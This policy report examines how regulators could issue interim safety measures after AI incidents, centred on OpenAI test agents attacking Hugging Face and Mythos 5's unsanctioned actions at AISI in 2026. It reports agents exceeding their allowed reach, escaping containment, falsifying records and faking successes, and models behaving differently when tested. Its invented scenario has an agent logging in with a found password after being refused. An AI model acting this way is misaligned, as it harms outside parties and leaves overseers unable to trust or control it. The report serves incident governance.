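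Others issued advice while the inquiries were still open, mainly for possible victims of an attack. On July 16, before it knew which model was responsible, Hugging Face recommended that users replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It also advised security teams to keep a capable AI model ready to run on their own machines, after it had trouble with commercial ones. On July 27 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for corporate security chiefs. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the case, by July 28 the vendor of the software the agents had broken through had released notes on a new version that listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

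The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR urged AI companies in late July to log incidents and have the worst ones investigated. That would help companies learn from an incident, but the advice didn't cover what developers running similar tests should change before their next test.

AISI came closest to issuing an interim safety recommendation. In its August 4 report, it advised "AISI and other evaluators" to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default, to monitor tests as they run, and to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task. AISI published this advice while admitting that it did not know what the model had believed. But it wrote most of the advice as a description of its own plans, and no other organization had to reply.

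The advice might have done more good two weeks earlier. When OpenAI made its statement on July 21, it knew that models with reduced safeguards had attacked an outside company during a hacking test. That would have justified a short warning that anyone running similar tests should check what their agents could reach and monitor them during the tests. OpenAI instead described its own precautions and invited security teams to apply for access to its models.

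Four days later, Mythos 5 began its unsanctioned activity at AISI, in a test with open internet access and no live monitoring. AISI later wrote that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. AISI might not have acted on a warning within four days, but OpenAI could have sent one with little effort.

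## Who has the power to issue urgent measures about AI today?

Of the main public bodies that deal with AI safety in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, only the European Commission can require an AI developer to restrict or withdraw a model without going to court. Its power to enforce this took effect on August 2, 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

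To act urgently on an incident, a body needs the power to learn that it happened, to get evidence from a company that may not want to share it, and to recommend or order a change. In aviation, the NTSB can demand records and recommend a change, and the FAA can order one. For AI, these powers are spread across different bodies, some of which have only one of them. The table shows the position in December 2026.

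| Body | Can it learn of an incident? | Can it demand evidence? | Can it recommend or order action? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Yes, if the incident meets a narrow definition | No | It can advise, but not order |
| California Attorney General | No special reporting channel | Yes, by subpoena | It can ask a court for an order |
| New York Department of Financial Services | From January 1, 2027 | Perhaps, depending on the rules it writes | It can write and enforce rules under the new law |
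| European Commission | Yes, for serious incidents involving the most capable models | Yes, including access to the model | It can require changes, restrictions or a recall |
| UK AI Security Institute | Only from its own tests or if someone tells it | No | It can advise |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Only from its own tests or if someone tells it | No | It can advise |
| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Yes, from federal agencies | Yes, from federal agencies | It can order federal civilian agencies to act |

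### What companies must report to the states

California's incident reporting law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, the ones that take the most computing power to train. The statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

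The law firm O’Melveny lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person is hurt or killed
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed
- a catastrophic risk materializes, which the California Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage

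The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which a company may have to report even if nobody is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. According to Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, and all three states define a critical safety incident the same way.

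The reports can be very short. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the RAISE Act requires a company to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. That may be enough to alert an official, but it would rarely support a hazard finding. New York's financial regulator may be able to ask for more, because the final law gives it broad authority to write rules (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

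Developers might never see another company's incident report, even if it could help them. California exempts these reports from its public records law, according to a copy of the bill published by Sidley. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state would share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services must also produce an anonymized report each year, starting in January 2027. An annual report could reveal trends, but it may come too late for a developer about to run a risky test similar to one that recently went wrong.

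### Why OpenAI did not have to report the July attack

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Office later said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. The law also did not cover the other break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after OpenAI.

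Nobody was physically hurt in July, so the only category that could have applied was deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explained why even that was doubtful. The category covers only a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing hacking ability and had not meant to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exclusion for tests probably did not apply. But when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and it was hard to show that an attack with limited damage had made a catastrophe more likely.

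Two weeks after the hearing, METR published findings about falsified records and faked successes, which strengthened the evidence of deception. The question about catastrophic risk remained open. Even so, Snow's answer may have been right given what the state knew on August 10, but less clearly right by the end of the month.

This is a serious flaw in the definition, because a company may have to investigate an incident before knowing whether it has to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce that information. They want companies to report unexpected behavior and safety failures even when nobody has been harmed, similar to how ICAO treats a near miss between aircraft.

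The length of the reporting deadline would also have mattered in July. If the law had required OpenAI to report the takeover of its shared software service within 72 hours of discovering it on July 5, the state would have known by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A report due within 15 days could have arrived as late as July 20, a week after the attack ended. The earlier report could have prevented harm only if an official had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to stop its tests.

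Arnold and Llerena think that many incidents, including this one, could have more relaxed deadlines so that companies can focus on containing the damage. They suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report later. A relaxed deadline makes sense for the full report, but the notice should come quickly if other developers are running similar tests. AISI's incident began only 12 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

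Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any companies were complying with the existing law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

### Efforts to strengthen the state laws, and to override them

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state has since taken several steps, but most will take time to have an effect.

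On September 9, Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI companies. One sets criteria for organizations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A software trade group opposed both, arguing that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. Newsom wrote in *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) that the verification organizations would review models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. This resembles part of the NTSB's job, but it differs from investigating an incident while the danger continues.

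The same order, issued on September 18, told state agencies to draft new safety rules, including one for a "kill switch" to shut down a dangerous model (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Officials cannot use a draft rule to stop a test. Two months after the order, the governor's office announced its next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

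The federal government, however, has been trying to limit state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would need help from Congress or the courts. Some members of Congress had already tried to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill, an attempt that 36 state attorneys general opposed in a joint letter (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)).

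The state laws had survived as of November 2026. That month the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and decide how officials should sort through it.

### What the European Commission can require

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission much stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the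 environment.

The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific.

| What the model led to, or may have led to | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
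| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. While the incident continues, the company updates its report at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The NTSB similarly separates early facts from a final conclusion. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act.

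The reporting duty began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, did not change these dates. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as ones used in hiring, to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Act's separate incident reporting rules for those systems, which set deadlines of 2 to 15 days, will presumably have little effect until then.

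Once the Commission knows of an incident, it can demand documents and other information it needs to check whether a provider is complying, and it sets the deadline in each request. If the answers are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It must consult a board of representatives from the member states before the evaluation.

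The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls each of these a "request", but a provider who refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission normally has to give a company at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure. It can skip that step if the matter is too urgent, much as the FAA can skip public comment for good cause. But evaluating a complex model could take weeks, and the Commission has had these enforcement powers for only four months. It could act fastest if the provider offered to fix the problem, because it can make such a promise legally binding.

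The Act also might not have covered all of the July attack. Its duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, so OpenAI might have had to report that model's role, but a company could argue that the law doesn't cover an attack by an unreleased prototype. Like California's exclusion for certain tests, this leaves a gap in the rules for some of the riskiest work.

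European regulators have used privacy law to act quickly against an AI company before. In March 2023, ten days after a leak exposed some ChatGPT users' information, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data while it investigated. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The authority could act because the law already gave it emergency powers, but those powers would not help much with a danger unrelated to personal data.

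### Two institutes that rely on cooperation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) probably knows more than most regulators about how dangerous models behave, but it can't compel a company to do anything. It is part of a government department, and Parliament has not given it legal powers of its own. Developers voluntarily let it test their models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also can't demand a company's records or stop it from running a model. It is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, publishes evaluations and helps write technical standards.

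With voluntary access, a company may share more with engineers who can help it than with a regulator who might fine it, and neither institute needs a legal finding before it warns people. But a company can withdraw its cooperation when an investigation becomes embarrassing, which is when investigators most need it. The institutes may also hesitate to publish a warning if they fear losing access to the next model.

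On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain will pursue it while it chairs the G20 in 2027. The proposal has no reporting deadline or signatories yet. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in December, so AISI may have to wait some time for powers of its own.

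### California takes OpenAI to court

A government can also use general laws against a company after an incident. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, subpoenaed the company on September 30, and sued it on November 16, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The lawsuit came 126 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

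The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

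The investigation seems to have revealed incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public. If so, other developers went months without knowing about most of them. However, the complaint gives only one side's account, and many of the incidents may have been minor.

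The state is also seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be only $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, so the total could be much higher. An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would matter more for safety than the money.

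A lawsuit is a poor way to issue an urgent measure. A judge can grant a preliminary order before trial, but the state has to persuade the judge that it needs one, and the company can appeal. A company facing a lawsuit also has good reason to be careful about what it tells investigators. ICAO tries to avoid this problem by keeping safety recommendations separate from blame, whereas Bonta has to prove that OpenAI broke the law.

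### Emergency orders on cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues the closest US equivalent to an emergency airworthiness directive for software. Under federal law (44 U.S.C. 3553), the department can issue an emergency directive when a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, flaw or incident seriously endangers an agency's information security. CISA can act without knowing who is behind an attack or how many attempts have succeeded. It can tell agencies to install an update, search for intruders or disconnect a product.

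CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies, and they cover systems that contractors run for those agencies. They do not cover military or intelligence agency systems, and private companies do not have to follow them. If a flaw in an AI product threatened government networks, CISA could tell civilian agencies to stop using the product, but it could not order OpenAI to stop a test on OpenAI's own computers.

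CISA's Emergency Directive 25-03, issued in September 2025, shows how the process works. That May, government agencies had asked Cisco, which makes network equipment, to help investigate attacks on some of its firewalls. Cisco found that hackers were using previously unknown flaws, and released fixes on September 25. CISA issued the directive the same day, giving agencies until the end of the next day to check their most exposed devices for signs of a break-in, send CISA the results and install the updates.

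The agencies therefore had about a day to act on a danger that investigators had been studying for four months. Some of that delay was probably necessary, because announcing a software flaw before a fix exists can help other attackers find it. Warning airlines about a cracked bearing carries no such risk, but a warning about an AI incident would if it explained how the agents had broken out.

CISA can also issue binding operational directives, which set continuing requirements for agencies. In June 2026 it issued one that sets deadlines for fixing flaws according to their risk (Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days* linked the shorter deadlines to growing threats from AI. A standing rule like this lets CISA set a new deadline without writing a new directive each time.

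In October, CISA found that hackers were exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on October 27 that agencies had until Thursday, October 29, to install the fixes. DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026) reported that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. CISA was right not to wait for that information, because installing an update usually takes much less work than recovering from a break-in.

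Agencies do not always comply with binding directives. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that more than 75% of federal civilian agencies missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services, and said CISA had no power to enforce its directives (Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). CISA can't penalize another government department the way the FAA can take away an airline's right to fly for ignoring its orders.

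### The board that reviewed incidents afterward

The United States also had a body that investigated major cybersecurity incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, modeled partly on the NTSB. Its members were government officials and private experts with other jobs, and it could not compel anyone to provide evidence.

The board's first review shows how its role differed from CISA's. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a piece of software built into thousands of other products. About a week later, CISA issued an emergency directive that gave agencies six days to deal with the flaw. The board published its review in July 2022, about seven months after the disclosure, with advice on how organizations could find and fix such flaws faster. Its later review of a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service was also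 valuable, because it found that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in. But neither review was meant to protect people during the first days of an attack.

In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board had not finished investigating how hackers linked to China broke into US phone companies. Congress had never written the board into law, so the department could dismiss the members without its approval.

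## How could an AI investigative body act within days?

An AI investigative body could act within days if it could get a company's records on the first day and issue recommendations once it found a hazard, without waiting to learn why the model behaved as it did. No US agency has that job today. Several groups and lawmakers have proposed parts of it, but their proposals focus on investigating incidents or shutting models down and cover interim recommendations much less.

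### Proposals for an AI investigator

After the attack on Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body modeled on the NTSB. It would be able to compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR, Common Dreams reported. They said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had OpenAI's consent to do so. Their argument is mainly about getting evidence, not about how soon the body should publish advice.

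The idea predates the attack. In 2024, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that an independent agency investigate the root cause of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. This wording ties the recommendations to the root cause, whereas the NTSB can make urgent recommendations without knowing it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed that a government agency could also require changes from all the relevant AI companies after an incident. The proposal does not specify how the agency should decide when to recommend or enforce these changes.

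A bipartisan bill proposed in November 2026 would create a board to review cybersecurity and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series*). The Aspen Policy Academy, a training program, has designed an investigation process for Utah's AI office in which companies pledge to publish their findings (StateScoop, *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*).

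Other bills would give existing departments some of the powers an investigator would need. The table covers four, all from the summer of 2026.

| Bill | Can officials demand evidence? | What could they do before knowing the cause? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *AI Kill Switch Act* (House) | Yes, by subpoena | The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to limit access to a model or shut it down. The order has no expiry date |
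| *FRONTIER Act* (House) | Not to investigate an incident | The Commerce Department could suspend or restrict a model, for 45 days at first |
| *AI Incident Reporting Act* (House) | Yes, to check that companies are reporting | The Commerce Department could pass reports to other agencies to help them prevent harm |
| *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Senate) | No, incident reports are voluntary | A new AI Risk Board would write best practices, but not for particular incidents |

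None of the four provides for an independent investigator who issues interim recommendations. The two that allow emergency orders might not have helped in July. The Kill Switch Act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test. The FRONTIER Act allows an order only if a model poses a present or impending risk of a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

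The FRONTIER Act would at least have made reporting more likely, because it counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. Companies would have to report such incidents within 72 hours. But the government could not demand documents to find out what had happened, a weakness that *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out. The bill would also override the incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan.

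Officials have sometimes improvised with existing powers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Export controls can be quick, but they do not make anyone responsible for finding out what went wrong or warning other developers.

In early December, House Democrats signaled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that agencies were not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

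### A procedure for the first month and after

The procedure below is an inference from how the NTSB, the FAA and the CDC work, with a few details borrowed from the bills. It does not come from any of these proposals. It assumes Congress has created a five-member AI investigation board that can demand records and make recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them.

| Stage | Evidence required | Who decides | Recipients | Form of words |
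| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First day | A credible report that a model caused harm, or nearly did | The investigator on duty | The developer and anyone known to be affected | "We have an unconfirmed report of this behavior. Keep all records." |
| First week | A hazard finding | Three of the five board members, voting in writing | Everyone who could be running a similar risk, and the regulator | "This can happen. We do not know why. We recommend the following until this date." |
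| First month | Replies from recipients, log searches and early test results | The full board | The same recipients and the public | "We are renewing, changing or withdrawing our advice for these reasons." |
| Final report | An explanation of the cause that has survived testing and review | The full board, in public | Everyone | "The probable cause was as follows." |

On the first day, the investigator asks the company for very little, so one official can approve the request. Keeping records costs a company almost nothing, but losing them could ruin the investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools an agent could use. The Kill Switch Act would also require a company that receives an order to preserve the model's weights. The weights should stay usable so that investigators can replay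 the incident.

The board should accept reports from anyone, because the first report may come from a victim, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, developers would have up to seven days to report an incident, or less if the danger was continuing, and could report before they had all the facts. They would also have to report some near misses, including cases where only luck prevented serious harm.

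To make a hazard finding in the first week, the board needs to know that the behavior happened, that other people are exposed to it, and that the proposed measure would probably help. It should check at least two independent records, such as the developer's logs and the victim's, because agents can falsify a transcript. The developer gets 12 hours to correct factual errors in the draft but cannot veto it. This review is much shorter than the NTSB's review by the parties, and is fair only because the advice is temporary and the company may refuse it.

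Recipients must reply within days, because many AI incidents would be over before the 90 days that the Transportation Department gets to reply had passed. By the end of the month, the board publishes the replies and reconsiders its advice. If the danger is too serious for a recommendation, the board can ask the regulator for an order at any stage.

The final report can take a year. In Europe, companies have to investigate serious incidents themselves, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find. An independent board would make sure other developers could learn from the findings.

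### Measures that fit partial findings

A useful early measure would work whichever of several explanations of the incident proves correct. Cutting off an agent's internet access protects outsiders whether the agent was trying to cheat on a test or had misunderstood its instructions. Retraining the model requires a much better idea of the cause.

| Measure | Partial finding that would support it | Main drawback |
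| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict network access | The model reached systems it should not have | It also stops legitimate work that needs the internet |
| Suspend a feature | The harm happens mostly through one tool | The model may find another way |
| Return to an earlier version | The behavior began after an update | The old version may have flaws that the update fixed |
| Change a test environment | One kind of test leads to the behavior | It may hide the tendency without removing it |
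| Check logs for the same behavior | There is one confirmed case with a recognizable sign | It doesn't stop anything by itself |

The Kill Switch Act lists similar measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities and switching to an earlier version. It also directs officials to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. If a hospital or a power company depends on a model, a sudden shutdown could be more dangerous than the fault.

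Checking logs is often the best first step. It takes little effort, leaves the model running and shows how common the problem is, as inspections did for the MD-11's bearings. The board can then use the expected-cost rule to decide whether a stronger measure is worthwhile.

### An invented incident

Suppose a company called Halden sells an AI agent that manages office software. On Monday, March 1, 2027, a hospital reports that the agent was refused access to a payroll system, then found an administrator's password in a shared file and logged in with it. Nobody was hurt, and the agent only finished the task it had been given.

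The investigator on duty tells Halden and the hospital to keep their records. The next day she picks a random sample of 20,000 sessions in which a system had refused the agent access, and Halden searches them for logins that used a password nobody had assigned to the agent. She chooses the sample herself so that Halden cannot leave out the worst cases.

By Thursday evening, the search has found 12 such logins. Halden's customers have about 50,000 sessions a day in which a system refuses access, so the sample suggests about 30 unauthorized logins a day. With only 12 cases, the true figure could easily be from 15 to 52.

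All 12 cases happened when the agent's file search feature was on. The feature was on in only 40% of the sample, so if it made no difference, the chance of all 12 cases falling in that 40% would be about 1 in 60,000. The board still does not know why the agent ignores a refusal, but it has good evidence about how the agent gets the passwords.

Three board members approve this recommendation on Friday.

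| Part | Draft text |
| --- | --- |
| Date and recipients | March 5, 2027. To Halden, and to all developers of agents that can log in to other systems |
| Finding | Halden's agent sometimes uses passwords that nobody gave it after a system refuses it access. We estimate 15 to 52 cases a day |
| Confidence | High that this is happening and will continue. Moderate that turning off file search will stop most of it. We have not determined the cause |
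| Data date | 6 p.m. on March 4, 2027 |
| Advice to Halden | Turn off file search for agents that can log in to other systems. Tell affected customers to change their passwords |
| Advice to other developers | Search the last 30 days of logs for the same behavior, and tell us the result even if you find nothing |
| Reply deadline | March 8 for Halden, March 12 for others |
| Expiry date | March 19, unless the board votes to renew |
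| What would change this advice | Cases in which file search was off, or evidence that customers had authorized the logins |

Halden agrees on March 8. On March 11, another developer reports that its agent, which has no file search feature, has done the same thing with passwords from old emails. The board had identified the hazard correctly but had described too narrowly how it could arise.

On March 19 the board therefore replaces its advice with a recommendation that all developers block agents from using any password their operator has not assigned to them. Halden makes the change and turns file search back on. The two weeks without the feature inconvenienced its customers somewhat, but the measure was reasonable given what the board knew on March 5.

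By the end of the month, investigators have replayed 40,000 of the refusals. In half of them the agent saw only an error code, and in the other half a message explaining that an administrator had denied access. It used someone else's password 31 times in the first group and six times in the second. This suggests the agent often mistook a refusal for a technical fault. The six cases in the second group need another explanation, which the board may find when it studies how Halden trained the model. Developers can block the passwords without waiting for that explanation.

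### Should the investigator also be able to give orders?

The best argument for giving the investigator this power is speed. A second agency would need time to read the evidence and might disagree. A company can refuse a recommendation while the danger continues, and the FAA's responses after the Washington collision show that even a regulator may resist good advice. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* explains that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigates major incidents and changes the rules afterward.

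The best argument against letting the investigator also regulate is that it may have to judge its own decisions. The NTSB could name the FAA's helicopter route in the probable cause of the Washington collision because the NTSB had not drawn the route. When the two roles are not separated, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicize them, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Employees may also speak less freely to an investigator who can shut down their product.

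The case for separation is stronger if the regulator has to respond quickly. For example, it could have 48 hours after an interim recommendation to issue a short-term order or publish its reasons for not issuing one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the government would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing. However, *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill would not oblige the Commerce Secretary to act on an incident report.

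Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a regulator could use what a company tells investigators against that company. The AI Incident Reporting Act would stop governments from using a report to regulate or penalize the company that filed it, though they could still use it to prevent harm. A company would remain liable for anything that others proved with independent evidence. This protection should make companies more willing to report, but a regulator that already has the facts could spend months obtaining them again.

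### Can a finding about one model apply to others?

The FAA applies a finding to every aircraft of the same type design. The case for doing this is even stronger with copies of an AI model, because they have exactly the same weights, whereas airplanes of the same type differ in age and wear. If the copies also have the same tools and instructions, a danger found in one is present in all of them.

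Models from different companies have less in common, but their developers may make similar mistakes. Within a few weeks in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain agents (LawAI, 2026). These disclosures support general advice about test environments and monitoring.

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so one model's result doesn't show that all models are equally dangerous. A board that restricted every model because of the Mythos 5 result could penalize developers whose models rarely behave that way. The FAA had a similar problem when it extended the MD-11 grounding to older aircraft models.

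The board can deal with this by matching its requests to the strength of its evidence. A plausible similarity is enough to ask other developers to check their logs, because a needless check takes little effort. The board should recommend restrictions only if it has evidence from the model concerned or a closely related one, such as a version built from the same weights. In the invented incident, the request to check logs revealed the problem with emails.

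A model can also change while keeping its name. Under the FRONTIER Act, a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as a new feature, would count as a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. An investigator could use a similar test, with a lower threshold, to decide when to recheck an old finding.

### Would a public warning help attackers?

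Publishing an interim recommendation would be dangerous if it explained how to reproduce the behavior. An instruction that makes a popular agent steal passwords could spread within hours, before the developer had a fix. Cisco and CISA faced the same difficulty with the firewall flaws of 2025. Agents with internet access might also use a published method, as happened at AISI.

A confidential notice avoids this but reaches only the people the board knows about. It could miss a small company running the same model or a university about to start a similar test. Customers would not know to change their passwords. A company can also ignore a private notice without embarrassment.

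The board could usually describe the danger and the precaution publicly while keeping the method confidential. A warning that "agents are using passwords they find in shared files" would help customers and reveal very little to a skilled attacker. The board would share the exact prompts and technical flaws only with developers who need them, and set a date for publishing them once a fix is available. The Senate bill would similarly let its AI Risk Board meet in private to discuss sensitive flaws.

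A wholly confidential notice makes sense when even naming the affected product would show attackers where to look, and when users can do nothing to protect themselves. The secrecy should last only days or weeks, because other people may discover the flaw too. For less urgent problems, the think tank FAS has proposed a voluntary reporting hub modeled partly on aviation's confidential reporting system.

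### Can an investigator criticize the companies it depends on?

METR's report on OpenAI suggests that an investigative body can act even when it needs a company's permission to see the records, since the report embarrassed OpenAI. But METR acknowledged that concern about future access affected some of its drafting. An investigator that expects to ask for permission again next month has a reason to soften its wording or wait for one more document. Even a short delay is especially damaging to an interim recommendation.

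CAISI, which also relies on voluntary access, describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Funding can create dependence too. Just Security notes that Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions.

Any investigator will need companies' expertise. The NTSB relies on Boeing's engineers to understand Boeing's aircraft, but it does not need Boeing's permission to see the wreckage or publish a warning. An AI board would need the same legal rights, funding that companies do not control, and protection from the government. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that only a body established by statute is likely to last, and contrasts the NTSB with the short-lived Cyber Safety Review Board.

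Until Congress passes such a law, outside investigators could agree on terms with developers before anything goes wrong. A developer could promise to hand over specified logs within 24 hours and let the investigator publish a hazard finding within a week. The developer could ask the investigator to redact details that would help attackers, but not criticism. A company could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so publicly. Having terms in place would also save time at the start of an investigation.

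### Would new models make the advice obsolete?

Developers release new models so often that advice about one version may be out of date within months. If developers replace a faulty model before the board finishes studying it, they may reasonably ask why they should restrict its successor.

But companies and their customers can keep using an old version after a new one appears, and the new version may have the same fault because its developer trained it in a similar way. As with AISI's replays, a lower attack rate may also mean only that the newer model detects that it is being tested.

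How long advice stays useful depends on what it is about. In July 2026, advice to fix the weaknesses OpenAI's agents had first used would have been obsolete in less than a week, because the agents soon found another weakness. Advice to stop running hacking tests without reliable isolation and live monitoring would still have been useful when AISI ran its own test later that month.

The board should therefore base its advice on conditions such as network access, passwords and monitoring, and name a model version only when the danger seems specific to it. A developer that releases a replacement can ask the board to lift the advice early if it can show that the new model doesn't have the problem. The board would replay the incident with the new model and compare the result with logs from ordinary use, where the model is less likely to respond as if it were being tested.
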